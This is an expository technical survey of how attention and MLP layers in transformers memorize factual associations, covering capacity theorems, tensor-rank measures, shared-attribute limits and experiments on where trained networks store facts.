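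Comparing bits with parameters only makes sense if each parameter holds a limited number of bits, because a single number with enough digits could in principle encode the whole table. Nichani and colleagues round the linear memory's weights and show that about $\log d$ bits per weight are enough, so its capacity doesn't depend on extreme precision.

The bound may be too pessimistic for real facts because it treats the embeddings as given, without counting them as part of the model, and assumes that the facts are random. A model could save space on real facts by exploiting regularities. For example, someone born in Athens is usually a citizen of Greece.

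### Memorizing arbitrary prompts

Some other results on the capacity of attention give much smaller numbers, but they measure how many unrelated prompts a layer can memorize if each has an arbitrary next token, not how many facts it can store.

Mahdavi, Liao and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Memorization Capacity of Multi-Head Attention in Transformers*, prove that one attention layer can memorize at least

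$$H\,(\min(n, d_h) - 1) + 1$$

prompts of $n$ tokens, if $n$ is smaller than $d$ and the token vectors are sufficiently independent. When the prompts have at least $d_h$ tokens, this is $H(d_h-1)+1$. The proof adds one head at a time. Each new head takes care of $\min(n,d_h)-1$ new prompts, and on the earlier prompts a very sharp softmax holds its output fixed, so that it doesn't undo what the other heads have done. The "minus 1" is there because attention weights sum to 1. In the extreme case where every prompt consists of the same single context token, each head has to put all its attention on that token. It then gives the same output every time, and the layer can memorize just one prompt.

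*Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre, 2025) raises the number to $Hd_h + d$ and removes the limit on prompt length. The proof fixes everything except the output matrices. For each prompt, the heads then together produce $Hd_h$ numbers. The last token's own vector, which this model keeps, works like an extra head and contributes another $d$. If these lists of $Hd_h + d$ numbers are linearly independent across prompts, which is possible for up to $Hd_h + d$ prompts, one can solve a linear system for output matrices that send each list to any desired vector. The difficult part is showing that suitable attention patterns make the lists independent.

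The network for the first table above had $d = 100$ and $Hd_h = 1{,}100$. By this count it can memorize 1,200 arbitrary prompts, but by Theorem 3 it can recall 100,000 facts (still ignoring logarithms). The gap is actually wider, because each fact can appear among different noise words in an enormous number of prompts, and the network answers all of them correctly.

Most of the difference comes from the structure of the facts. The layer needs only 1,100 lookups, one for each subject and one for each relation, and gets the 100,000 facts by adding a subject lookup to a relation lookup. Arbitrary prompts have no parts the layer can reuse this way, so the proof has to set aside one dimension for each prompt.

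The proof also uses more parameters than recall needs, because it fixes all $d$ numbers of the output vector for each prompt, although recall only requires the right token to score highest. This takes close to $4d$ parameters per prompt. If the task requires a vector of $d$ numbers, this can't be improved by much, and Mahdavi and colleagues point out that their own count is then optimal up to a constant when $n$ is of the same order as $d$. For next-token prediction, $d$ can be smaller. Dana and colleagues go down to $d = 2$, placing the output tokens around a circle so that each scores highest in its own direction. This takes about eight parameters per prompt, though a large vocabulary would put the tokens very close together on the circle and require very precise weights.

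Their experiments fit this explanation. They trained attention-only networks with $d = 10$ and a vocabulary of 50 tokens on all 2,500 possible two-token prompts, each with a randomly chosen next token. For 20 heads of dimension 10, the bound of Dana and colleagues guarantees 210 correct pairs, or an accuracy of about 10% including lucky guesses. (The formula of Mahdavi and colleagues gives only 21, because the prompts are two tokens long.) In training, accuracy rose linearly with the number of heads, as the bound predicts, but much faster. With $d = 2$ and ten tokens, the slope was only about 1.3 times the predicted one. A smaller gap is expected if the waste comes from fixing $d$ numbers per prompt, since there is little to waste when $d = 2$.

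The comparison somewhat favors the trained networks, because they get credit for whichever pairs they happen to get right, while the bound holds for any list of prompts chosen in advance. It is also unclear how capacity grows with the head dimension. In the first experiments accuracy rose with the square of $d_h$, but with 200 tokens and $d = 50$ the growth was linear. Dana and colleagues suspect that the smaller networks were hard to train, but did not investigate further.

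### The rank of a fact table

If structure makes facts cheaper to store, it would be useful to measure how much structure a table has. Wong (2025), in *Paying Attention to Facts*, proposes the rank of a tensor. The idea is easiest to see in Wong's own example, which has eight facts:

| Subject | Born in | Lives in | Currency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrid | Singapore | Malaysia | |
| Bernard | Singapore | Singapore | |
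| Colin | Malaysia | Malaysia | |
| Malaysia | | | Ringgit |
| Singapore | | | Dollar |

The tensor is a three-dimensional array with one entry for each combination of subject, relation and attribute. The entry is 1 if the combination is a fact and 0 otherwise. The tensor's rank is the smallest number of simple arrays that add up to it. In a simple array, each subject, relation and attribute has a number, and each entry is the product of its three numbers.

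Storing each fact separately takes eight pieces. Grouping the subjects that share an answer to the same question brings this down to six, because each of the three relations has two distinct answers. The actual rank is five. Two of the pieces are the currencies, and the people need only three:

$$\begin{aligned}
&(\text{Astrid}+\text{Bernard})\otimes(\text{born}+\text{lives})\otimes\text{Singapore}\\
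+\;&\text{Colin}\otimes(\text{born}+\text{lives})\otimes\text{Malaysia}\\
+\;&\text{Astrid}\otimes\text{lives}\otimes(\text{Malaysia}-\text{Singapore}).
\end{aligned}$$

In other words, one can store Astrid as a copy of Bernard, plus a correction that moves her home from Singapore to Malaysia.

Wong defines a rank for an attention layer in a similar way and estimates it as at least $d + Hd_h$. Dana and colleagues arrived at the same expression, although Wong partly assumes it. To test the natural guess that a layer can store a table if its rank is at least as high as the table's, Wong trained very small layers, with at most four heads and $d$ of at most 6, on random tables of up to 200 facts. The guess was far too pessimistic, since layers with an estimated rank of up to 10 memorized tables with a rank of around 80 (strictly, an upper bound on the rank).

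One reason is that recall only requires the right answer to score highest. For example, $n$ questions with $n$ different answers can be represented by $n$ points around a circle, with each question sharing a point with its answer. The dot products between the points form a table of scores with rank 2, and each point still scores highest with itself. Taking the top-scoring answer to each question turns this into a table of rank $n$.

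The tensor also contains zeros for nonsensical questions, such as where Malaysia was born, and nobody tests these. In Wong's example, five facts have five different subjects, five different relations and the same answer. The tensor has rank five, but a model that always gives that answer gets every fact right. To reproduce the full tensor, the model would also have to give no answer to the nonsensical questions.

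Another problem is that the rank may not grow with the number of facts. If each subject has one attribute per relation and no two relations share attributes, as Nichani and colleagues assume, the rank is the number of distinct attributes. Both 100,000-fact tables above have a rank of 10,000. With ten times as many subjects, each table would have a million facts and take about ten times as many bits to store, but its rank would still be 10,000.

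The measure works better when the standard for recall is stricter. When Wong counted an answer as correct only if the model gave it a probability of at least 75%, layers could memorize tables whose rank was about three to four times the layers' estimated rank. At 95%, this fell to between one and two times. At 99%, the layers failed even on tables of lower rank than their own, perhaps because they needed more training. So the rank may be a reasonable guide to how many facts a small layer can recall with confidence, but it greatly underestimates how many the layer can recall when the correct answer only has to be the most probable one.

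Wong's experiments also indicate that a head's value and output matrices store more than its key and query matrices. Widening the value and output matrices raised accuracy more, even at the same total size. The proofs are consistent with this, since Dana and colleagues need only rank-one KQ matrices, and the KQ matrices in Nichani and colleagues' construction also have rank one. Shrinking the keys and queries in that second construction to one dimension would remove almost half of the attention parameters without losing any facts.

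## What an MLP layer adds as a store of facts

In Nichani and colleagues' attention-only construction, relations with many possible attributes require more parameters because the relation head has to output all of those attributes at once. An MLP layer can instead store a separate entry for each subject-relation pair.

### Raising similarity to a power

A linear memory fails when the small dot products between the input and the other stored inputs, about 0.03 each for $d = 1{,}000$, add up to more than the signal. If the memory used the cube of each dot product instead, the stored input that matches exactly would still count as 1, but a dot product of 0.03 would shrink to about 0.00003.

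With $d = 1{,}000$ and ten million one-to-one associations, the noise in a linear memory is about 3 times the signal. With cubes, it would be about 0.01 times the signal.

An MLP can compute such powers approximately. In the construction that Nichani and colleagues sketch for their Theorem 2, the first-layer matrix $W$ consists of random Gaussian numbers that have nothing to do with the facts. Neuron $i$ has a random direction $w_i$ and outputs $\sigma(w_i\cdot e_x)$ when the input is $x$. The associations are all in the second layer, where the row for neuron $i$ is

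$$v_i = \frac1m\sum_{z} h_k(w_i\cdot e_z)\,u_{f(z)} .$$

Here $h_k$ is the $k$-th Hermite polynomial. The third one, for example, is proportional to $t^3 - 3t$. These polynomials are useful because of how they average over random directions. For unit vectors $a$ and $b$, the average of $h_j(w\cdot a)\,h_k(w\cdot b)$ is $(a\cdot b)^k$ if $j = k$ and zero otherwise. The activation function $\sigma$ is a mixture of Hermite polynomials, so multiplying it by $h_k$ and averaging over many neurons removes everything except the $k$-th power. Up to a constant factor, the MLP then outputs

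$$V^\top\sigma(We_x) \approx \sum_z (e_x\cdot e_z)^k\,u_{f(z)} .$$

With $k = 1$ this is the linear memory again.

The number of neurons limits the accuracy of the approximation. For a wrong stored input, a single neuron's contribution is a random number of size around 1, even though the average over all neurons is tiny. Averaging over $m$ neurons reduces it to $1/\sqrt m$, the overlap between output vectors adds a factor of $1/\sqrt d$, and $N$ such terms with random signs add up to about $\sqrt{N/(md)}$. So $md$ has to exceed $N$. By Theorem 2, which includes the logarithmic factors, an MLP can store $N$ associations if $md$ is at least $N$ times a power of $\log N$. Increasing $k$ doesn't help beyond a certain point, because the number of neurons becomes the limit.

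The MLP has $2md$ parameters and the linear memory has $d^2$, so they store about the same amount per parameter. The MLP's advantage is that its size doesn't depend on $d$ alone, so one can add neurons without making every vector in the network longer.

An MLP also handles shared outputs better. The overlaps among 1,000 Greek landmarks are enough to overwhelm a linear memory with $d = 1{,}000$, but the MLP cubes each overlap before summing, which makes it much smaller. The full proof of Theorem 2, which also makes tiny adjustments to the first layer, doesn't require one-to-one associations.

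The proof assumes that $\sigma$ is a polynomial of high enough degree, which ReLU is not. But when Nichani and colleagues trained ReLU networks to map each token to itself, the largest $N$ a network could learn with 99% accuracy matched the prediction, with $md$ proportional to $N\log N$. When they allowed only 32 different outputs, so that many inputs shared each one, $N$ grew in proportion to $md$, without the logarithmic factor.

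In this construction, every row $v_i$ is a weighted sum over all $N$ associations, so no neuron is dedicated to a particular one. Dedicated neurons would be easier to interpret, but the layer would need many more of them. Huang and colleagues, who use orthogonal embeddings to keep their analysis simple, reserve three neurons for every possible pair of a subject and an attribute. A table with 10,000 subjects and 10,000 distinct attributes would require 300 million neurons. They point out that non-orthogonal embeddings would allow a much smaller MLP.

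### Copying with attention, looking up with the MLP

In Theorem 4 of Nichani and colleagues, this memory follows an attention layer. The heads find the subject and the relation with the same KQ matrices as before. Their OV matrices together act as the identity instead of storing facts, so the attention layer outputs $e_s + e_r$, the vector for "Parthenon" plus the vector for "country". The MLP maps this sum to "Greece".

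A linear map could not do this properly. It would send the sum to whatever it gives for "Parthenon" plus whatever it gives for "country", which is the attention-only scheme again. The MLP in the proof compares the prompt with every stored pair $(s', r')$ using a product of powers,

$$(e_s\cdot e_{s'})^p\,(e_r\cdot e_{r'})^k .$$

For the stored pair Parthenon and stone, the first factor is 1, but the second is close to zero, and so is the product. The pair Colosseum and country fails on the first factor. Only the pair that matches in both parts contributes fully. (In the full proof, the subject and relation vectors each occupy their own half of the dimensions, which lets the MLP treat them separately and reduces the size of the signal.)

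Up to constants and logarithms, the theorem requires

$$Hd_h \ge S + R, \qquad md \ge SR, \qquad m \ge \max_a C(a),$$

where $C(a)$ is the number of facts whose answer is $a$. The last condition is the remaining cost of shared answers. It is there because this proof uses a purely random first layer, without the adjustments that make it unnecessary in Theorem 2. The embedding dimension $d$ no longer has to exceed $R$ or $D$, because the network never outputs a whole list of attributes. It only has to be larger than a power of a logarithm, and not too small a root of $S$ and $R$.

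For the table with 10,000 subjects, ten relations and 1,000 attributes per relation, attention alone needed about 100 parameters per fact. If the attributes are spread evenly, each is the answer to ten facts. Again without constants and logarithms:

| | Attention alone | With MLP, same $d$ | With MLP, smaller $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding dimension $d$ | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Required $Hd_h$ | 10,010 | 10,010 | 10,010 |
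| MLP width $m$ | none | 100 | 1,000 |
| Attention, $Hd_hd$ | 10,010,000 | 10,010,000 | 1,001,000 |
| MLP, $md$ | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Parameters per fact | 100 | 101 | 11 |

(Counting every matrix would multiply the attention row by four and the MLP row by two.)

The MLP needs only one parameter per fact. But at the same embedding dimension, the whole network needs no fewer parameters than before, because nearly all of them go into finding and copying 10,010 different tokens. The MLP reduces the total only by allowing a smaller $d$. A large language model has many other uses for a large $d$, so it might not be able to shrink it. The MLP would still help with any relation that has more distinct attributes than the model has dimensions. With $d = 2{,}880$, as in gpt-oss-120b, the attention-only theorem doesn't cover a relation with 10,000 possible birthplaces, but Theorem 4 can.

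The table supports only limited conclusions because it compares two proofs rather than the best that each architecture can do. A more careful noise estimate would reduce the count for attention alone to around one parameter per fact when the attributes are evenly spread. The copying heads also look wasteful. They have to list every subject individually only because random embeddings share no feature that marks a token as a subject. With learned embeddings, a single head could presumably find them all.

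The hidden logarithmic factors are also enormous. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) give the proven parameter count for the MLP memory as $N\log^{12} N$, against a theoretical minimum of about $N\log N$. For 100,000 facts, the eleven extra logarithmic factors multiply to several hundred billion.

### Trading one kind of parameter for the other

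Theorems 3 and 4 together imply that a network can store its facts in the attention layer or in the MLP. In experiments by Nichani and colleagues, trained networks seem to use both, since the number of stored facts grew linearly with the parameter count even across network shapes that divided the parameters quite differently between the two layers.

They also varied the network while keeping one table of 1,024 facts, with 32 subjects, 32 relations and eight attributes per relation. Networks with fewer MLP parameters still reached an accuracy close to 1 if they had more attention parameters. More MLP parameters could also make up for fewer attention parameters, but only down to a minimum amount of attention, below which accuracy dropped. The theorems predict such a minimum, because both require $Hd_h$ to be at least about $S + R$. Storing more in the MLP doesn't help if the heads can't separate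 the subject and the relation from the noise words.

However, this table favors attention because it has four times as many relations as attributes per relation. Examining the same trade-off for a table with few relations and many attributes would be more informative, because the two theorems differ most there.

Most measurements on larger models also show storage capacity growing linearly with parameter count. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites a figure of about 2 bits per parameter, which Allen-Zhu and Li obtained by training GPT-2, LLaMA and Mistral models on invented biographies. It also cites a later figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter for random sequences. At 2 bits per parameter, the table with 10,000 subjects would take about half a million parameters. The 2026 paper reports that standard transformers can do substantially better than linear scaling.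 Random facts still require the same minimum number of bits, so the gain would have to come from storing more bits per parameter or from embeddings left out of the parameter count.

### What it means for a fact to be somewhere

If a network can trade attention for MLP parameters, there may be no single answer to where it stores a fact. The OV matrices and the MLP can both contribute to the score of "Greece", and two networks with identical answers can differ in how much of the score comes from each. Ravfogel and colleagues add a third possibility, in which the learned embedding of the subject already contains its attributes and the MLP only selects one.

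Recall failing after a layer is deleted is therefore weak evidence that the layer stores the facts. In the network of Theorem 4, deleting either the attention layer or the MLP destroys recall completely, although only the MLP contains the facts. A better test would change the content of one layer and check whether the answers change accordingly. Nichani and colleagues leave open whether one can tell which of the two layers holds a specific fact in a larger model.

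### An experiment in which attention won

Dana and colleagues compared two kinds of model on the task from their other experiments, memorizing a randomly chosen next token for each pair of tokens. One model had many attention heads and no MLP. The other had a single head followed by an MLP with a GELU activation, a smooth relative of ReLU. With the same number of parameters, the attention-only model memorized more pairs. Its accuracy also rose linearly with its size, unlike the MLP model's. The results were similar with a larger vocabulary and embedding dimension, and with five layers instead of one.

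Their explanation is that MLPs are harder to train. When the attention-only model had finished learning, the MLP model still stored fewer facts than it could hold. They expect this to matter less for large language models, and suggest that facts may end up in MLPs because MLPs have greater capacity.

This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Every model trained for 4,096 steps with a learning rate that fell from 0.1 to 0.05, which is very high for Adam, a training algorithm whose usual default is 0.001. Nichani and colleagues trained for four times as many steps and kept the best of three learning rates between 0.001 and 0.01. A longer run at a lower rate would have been a simple way to check the explanation. The MLP model's single head may also have limited it, since everything the MLP receives about the first token passes through that head.

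The result shows that an MLP's theoretical capacity does not guarantee that it will store more after a fixed amount of training. It provides little evidence about facts with subjects and relations, because the pairs in this task are arbitrary.

### Building a more compact MLP

Dugan and colleagues bring the proven cost of an MLP memory much closer to the minimum. They use a gated MLP, the type in most recent language models, where each neuron multiplies two numbers computed from the input:

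$$\text{MLP}(x) = D\,E\,\big(\sigma(Gx)\odot Ax\big).$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of the two vectors. The construction consists of an encoder, which gives each input a short code, and a decoder, which expands the code into a full output vector.

An encoder that only has to produce one number per input can use a random, fixed $G$. The gates $\sigma(Gx)$ are then constant for each stored input, so the output depends linearly on the entries of $A$. The $N$ stored inputs give $N$ linear equations, and each neuron adds $d$ unknowns. With about $N/d$ neurons, there are as many unknowns as equations, and the system has an exact solution for almost any set of inputs. This uses about $2N$ parameters, half of them random.

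Producing all $d$ numbers of an output vector this way would take about $2dN$ parameters, which is far too many. The encoder therefore produces only $c$ numbers, and a random $d \times c$ matrix $D$ expands them to $d$. The code for an output is its ideal output vector multiplied by $D^\top$. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, this random projection distorts dot products only slightly if $c$ is proportional to $\log N$, so the right answer still has the highest score. The whole MLP then needs on the order of $N\log N$ parameters, the same growth as the theoretical minimum.

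This holds when the output vectors are reasonably well separated. Dugan and colleagues measure this separation with the decodability $\rho$, and the required code length grows as $1/\rho^2$. $\rho$ also predicted how large an MLP had to be when they trained it by gradient descent instead of constructing it, which suggests that poorly separated output vectors are a problem for any method.

In tests, the construction needed between 5 and 150 times fewer parameters than that of Nichani and colleagues. MLPs trained in the ordinary way needed about 20 times fewer than the new construction. Training the construction's encoder and decoder reduced this gap to about a factor of four. So the construction gets the growth rate right, but trained MLPs use their parameters more efficiently in some way that it doesn't capture.

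### Getting a transformer to use it

The facts stored in an MLP are useful only if the rest of the network retrieves them. To test this, Dugan and colleagues put an MLP that already stored facts into a one-layer transformer, froze the MLP's weights and trained everything else. Each prompt contained one key token among meaningless ones, and the transformer had to output the value that the MLP stored for that key.

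High accuracy on this task would not show that the transformer uses the facts stored in the MLP, because the attention layer could have memorized them during training. The researchers therefore replaced the MLP after training with one that stored different facts and measured the transformer's accuracy on the new facts, which they call fact-adaptive accuracy. If attention had learned that key A goes with value B, it would keep favoring B after the swap, whereas a transformer that relies on the MLP should switch to the new value immediately.

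They reached more than 99% on this test, but only after changing the architecture in four ways:

- The MLP used the same embeddings as the transformer, so that a copied token vector was a valid input for it.
- They removed the residual connections, which normally carry a layer's input past it.
- They froze the normalization step before the MLP.
- They fixed the value and output matrices of the attention layer to the identity.

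The last change turns the attention layer into the copying device of Theorem 4 and removes the matrices in which attention would otherwise store facts. The four changes together are sufficient, though some may be unnecessary. The result doesn't show how an ordinary transformer would divide fact storage between attention and the MLP, because the modified one could store facts almost only in the MLP.

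Some MLPs that stored the facts correctly were still hard for the transformer to use. Dugan and colleagues could make an MLP hold more facts by rescaling the output vectors to spread them out more evenly, but the transformer then retrieved a smaller share of those facts. The MLPs were harder to use when their output changed more sharply in response to small changes in the input.

In *MLPs are Hebbians*, a follow-up by several of the same people, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to imprecise copying. Softmax leaves a little attention on the meaningless tokens, so the MLP receives a slightly wrong vector, and the error grows with the length of the prompt. The right answer therefore has to score clearly higher than the others on the exact input. In one experiment, they froze an attention layer and inserted MLPs of increasing width. The MLPs got every fact right on exact inputs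 as soon as the smallest margin was above zero, but the whole transformer matched that accuracy only at larger widths.

They also give a simpler construction, in which each neuron multiplies two random projections of the input. Averaged over many neurons, this yields the square of the similarity between inputs, the same idea as the cubes above with a lower power. For random embeddings, they prove that the margin is at least

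$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{N\log N}{md}}$$

for some constant $C$. By this formula, raising the guaranteed margin from zero to one half takes four times as many parameters. That is a real cost, but it is a constant factor, so the number of parameters still grows only as $N\log N$ as long as the copying errors stay small enough.

Swapping MLPs can also edit facts. Garcia and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on sentences about books and their authors, with the facts in a frozen MLP, and then replaced it with an MLP in which 10% of the facts were different. The swap scored 0.999 out of 1 on a combined measure of changing the right facts, leaving the others alone and handling paraphrases. AlphaEdit, the best existing editing method they tried, scored 0.550. The model's perplexity on the rest of the text, a measure of how badly it predicts each word, rose by only 2%. The method depends on knowing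 that the facts are in the MLP. They used a frozen MLP to ensure this, but ordinary pretraining does nothing to keep facts out of the attention weights.

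## Choosing the right attribute when relations share answers

The attention-only constructions described so far assume that no attribute belongs to two relations. Real relations often break this rule. People are born in cities, for example, and they also work in them:

| Subject | Born in | Works in |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Boston | Denver |
| Alice | Denver | Boston |

A subject head raises the scores of both cities for either person, because both are attributes of that person. A relation head also raises both scores, whichever relation the prompt names. The two cities therefore tie on every prompt, and no other choice of scores gets all four answers right.

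### Why two separate scores are not enough

Let $F_s(a)$ be the amount that all heads together add to the score of attribute $a$ when they read subject $s$, and let $G_r(a)$ be the amount they add when they read relation $r$. The total score is $F_s(a) + G_r(a)$. Using initials for the names, the cities and the relations, the four correct answers require

$$\begin{aligned}
F_J(B) + G_b(B) &> F_J(D) + G_b(D)\\
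F_J(D) + G_w(D) &> F_J(B) + G_w(B)\\
F_A(D) + G_b(D) &> F_A(B) + G_b(B)\\
F_A(B) + G_w(B) &> F_A(D) + G_w(D).
\end{aligned}$$

If we add the four lines, the same eight terms appear on both sides, so a number would have to be greater than itself. Therefore, at most three of the four answers can be right. Filler words also contribute to the scores, but they cancel too if they are the same in all four prompts. The argument holds for any $F$ and $G$, so more heads, more dimensions or better embeddings would not help. This is the XOR problem, which a linear classifier can't solve.

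The problem of two exactly reversed rows is almost unavoidable in the task that Ravfogel and colleagues study, where each relation matches the $S$ subjects one-to-one with the same $S$ attributes. Suppose an additive model answers every question about relation $r$ correctly, and add up the winning scores of all subjects. Each attribute is the answer exactly once, so $G_r$ contributes the same total as it would under any other one-to-one matching. The correct matching must therefore have the largest total of $F$. But $F$ doesn't depend on the relation, so an additive model can answer every question correctly only if all relations have the same matching.

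The scores are additive only if the attention a head gives to the subject does not depend on the relation, and the attention it gives to the relation does not depend on the subject. The constructions of Nichani et al. and Vasudeva et al. meet this condition because the query always comes from the same end marker or separator, and a head gives the same attention score to every subject it handles.

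### Making attention depend on the pair

A single attention layer can solve the table if it breaks this condition. Even a fixed query is enough, because tokens compete for attention in the softmax. Take one head for birthplaces and one for workplaces, with these attention scores:

| Token | Birthplace head | Workplace head |
|---|---|---|
| born in | 0 | $2\beta$ |
| works in | $2\beta$ | 0 |
| Jack, Alice | $\beta$ | $\beta$ |
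| everything else | 0 | 0 |

When the prompt contains "works in", that token takes nearly all of the birthplace head's attention, and the head's OV matrix maps it to zero. When the prompt contains "born in", the person's name has the highest attention score instead, and the OV matrix maps Jack to Boston and Alice to Denver. In the workplace head, the two relations swap roles. Because the relation determines which head attends mainly to the name, each head can store its own table of answers.

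This needs one head per relation but may not need many more parameters than before. The low-rank version of Nichani and colleagues' first theorem shows that a matrix of rank $d_h$ can store $S$ one-to-one associations if $d_h d$ exceeds $S$ by logarithmic factors. $R$ heads would then need about $SR$ parameters in total, or one per fact. This rough count assumes that prompts have no noise words and that there are few relations compared with $d$.

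An MLP after the attention layer also solves the problem. Suppose the embeddings are one-hot and attention copies both tokens into one vector. A neuron that computes $\operatorname{ReLU}(x_{\text{Jack}} + x_{\text{born}} - 1)$ is then active only when both tokens are present, and it can add 1 to Boston's score. Four such neurons store the whole table. The MLP memory of Huang and colleagues handles shared answers in essentially this way.

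Deeper networks have more ways to choose the right attribute, because the vector at the relation's position can already contain information about the subject. Chughtai and colleagues found signs of this in Pythia's mixed heads, where even the output drawn from the relation's words often favors the right attribute.

### Putting the answers in the embedding

All these solutions treat the token vectors as given. Ravfogel and colleagues instead choose a vector for the subject that already contains all of the subject's answers, so the rest of the network only has to select one.

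Their Theorem 4.1 starts by giving each attribute a code, a list of $6\log_2 S$ entries that are each $+1$ or $-1$. The dot product of a code with itself is $6\log_2 S$. If one draws the codes at random, then with positive probability no two different codes have a dot product above three quarters of that, so a suitable set exists. A subject's embedding is a stack of $R$ codes, one for its attribute under each relation. For the two people above, the stacks are

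$$x_{\text{Jack}} = (v_{\text{Boston}},\, v_{\text{Denver}}), \qquad x_{\text{Alice}} = (v_{\text{Denver}},\, v_{\text{Boston}}).$$

The theorem gives two ways to read out the correct block.

In the version with an MLP, the prompt is just the subject followed by the relation, and the relation's vector contains only its number $j$, in a coordinate of its own. Attention is uniform and simply adds the two vectors. For each block $\ell$, the MLP computes $z = 2|j-\ell|$, which is zero for the requested block and at least 2 for all others. It then applies

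$$\operatorname{ReLU}(v - z) - \operatorname{ReLU}(-v - z)$$

to each entry $v$ of the block. If $z = 0$, the result is $v$. If $z \ge 2$, both terms are zero, because $v$ is only $\pm 1$. Adding up the blocks leaves the code of the right attribute.

For Jack and "born in", the neurons pass Boston's code through and set Denver's to zero. For "works in", they pass Denver's through and set Boston's to zero. The same neurons work for Alice because they store no information about who was born where.

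This version needs an embedding dimension of $6R\log_2 S + 1$ and an MLP whose width is proportional to $R\log S$. The MLP has three layers instead of the usual two because it has to compute $z$ first. Storing the $R$ values of $z$ in the relation's vector would remove the extra layer but require $R - 1$ more dimensions.

The version without an MLP has $R$ attention heads of dimension $6\log_2 S$. The relation is the last token, so it supplies the query. In head $j$, the query is positive if the prompt names relation $j$ and negative otherwise. The subject's key is positive and the relation's key is negative. If the prompt names relation $j$, the head therefore attends to the subject, and its value matrix copies out code block $j$. Otherwise, the head attends to the relation token and adds nothing, because that token has zeros in all the code blocks.

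This works much like the birthplace and workplace heads above, except that the query changes with the relation and the OV matrices no longer store any facts. It takes only $6\log_2 R$ more dimensions than the MLP version. The proof also describes a deeper variant with two heads per layer and $1 + \log_2 R$ layers. The first layer copies the stack to the relation's position, and each later layer reads one binary digit of the relation's number and deletes the half of the remaining blocks that doesn't match. For 16 relations, this variant uses five layers of two heads each instead of one layer of 16 heads.

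If each attribute belongs to only one subject and one relation, the embeddings can be even simpler. Ravfogel and colleagues give each attribute a vector that combines a code for its subject with a code for its relation. Attention adds the subject and relation vectors, and the sum is the answer's vector. This needs only about $6\log_2(SR)$ dimensions and no MLP. But this construction can't represent two landmarks in the same country, because "Greece" would need two different vectors.

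### Where the facts went

In both versions of the theorem, changing Jack's birthplace to Denver would change only his row in the embedding table, not the attention or MLP weights. The logarithm in the theorem therefore describes how many dimensions each vector needs, not how much the network stores in total. The table has $S$ of these vectors, so its size grows slightly faster than the number of subjects.

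For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, each code has 72 entries and each embedding has 1,153. The codes in the table take up about 4.7 million bits, about seven times the minimum. Any scheme needs at least 692,000 bits to store the 65,536 facts, since each relation is one of $4{,}096!$ possible matchings. Ravfogel and colleagues say that the total parameter count is similar to that of earlier constructions. They see the advantage in computation, because a network reads only the embedding rows of the tokens in its prompt but must multiply by its attention and MLP matrices at every token.

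This probably also explains the better-than-linear scaling in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* Across 11 tables of 45 to 49,920 facts, the smallest embedding dimension that allowed perfect recall in a one-layer transformer grew with the logarithm of the number of facts, and a statistical test rejected a power law. But the paper's parameter counts leave out the trained embedding table, which had more rows when there were more facts.

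Nichani and colleagues' lower bound doesn't conflict with any of this, because it leaves out the embeddings. Whether that is reasonable depends on the network. In a language model, many names span several tokens, so there may be no single embedding row that could hold a person's attributes. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the stack might form in the middle layers instead.

### What trained networks do

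To test whether training finds such embeddings, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random matchings between 4,096 subjects and 4,096 attributes, with 2 to 16 relations. Attention was uniform, so the embeddings and an ordinary two-layer MLP had to select the right attribute. In a control, they froze the input embeddings at their random starting values and trained everything else, including the attributes' output vectors.

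With learned embeddings, the networks recalled every fact at $d = 128$ or more, for every number of relations. With frozen embeddings and 16 relations, they needed $d = 512$. The MLP was always four times as wide as $d$, so it had about 131,000 parameters at $d = 128$ and 2.1 million at $d = 512$. These thresholds are coarse because the researchers tried only six dimensions. A network with learned embeddings reached 99% accuracy at $d = 64$, while the proof would require $d = 1,153$. Trained networks evidently overlap the codes much more tightly than the proof does, perhaps because the right answer only has to score highest.

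A second experiment fixed the number of relations at 8 and varied the number of subjects from 128 to 32,768. With learned embeddings, the dimension needed for 95% accuracy grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects. With frozen embeddings, the required dimension grew roughly in proportion to the number of subjects when the MLP's width was fixed at 64, and with the square root of that number when the width was $4d$. Both results are expected if the weights have to store the facts, because the MLP's parameter count is proportional to $d$ in the first case and to $d^2$ in the second.

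The trained embeddings also had the predicted structure. For each relation, the researchers fitted a linear map from subject vectors to attribute vectors and tested it on held-out subjects. The map found the right attribute almost every time if the network was large enough. With frozen embeddings, accuracy was at chance because random vectors contain no facts. The researchers could also use these maps to change a subject's attribute for one relation. The network's answer usually changed to match, while its answers for other relations mostly stayed the same. These scores are somewhat optimistic because the researchers report them at the best value of a tuning parameter for each network.

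The strongest evidence that the MLP is a selector comes from testing it on new facts. Ravfogel and colleagues froze a trained network, drew new random matchings, and used the fitted maps to calculate subject vectors that would encode the new attributes. They then put these vectors into the embedding table without further training. The network reached what they call substantial accuracy on the new facts, while the same procedure gave near-chance accuracy in the control with frozen embeddings.

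Dugan and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, in which they replaced the MLP and the answers changed to match. Each network's design favored its result, since Dugan and colleagues had frozen a fact-storing MLP, and Ravfogel and colleagues gave every subject its own trainable vector. The transfer also doesn't rule out that the MLP stores some of the original facts.

### Errors in networks that are too small

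When $d$ is too small, the blocks have to share dimensions, so the selected block should contain traces of the others. The typical error would then be to give Jack's workplace as his birthplace. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this with 16 relations by comparing networks of similar accuracy:

| Embeddings | $d$ | Accuracy | Errors that name another attribute of the same subject | Median rank of the right answer on errors |
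|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 24 | 6% | 78% | 36 |
| Frozen | 128 | 7% | 10% | 124 |
| Learned | 48 | 59% | 84% | 3 |
| Frozen | 256 | 55% | 39% | 7 |

In the learned network with $d = 48$, the right attribute received 36% of the probability on average, and the subject's other attributes together received 34%. A random wrong answer would be one of those other attributes only 0.37% of the time. The other kinds of error the researchers predicted, such as giving the attribute of a subject with a similar vector, were much rarer, at about 3% each.

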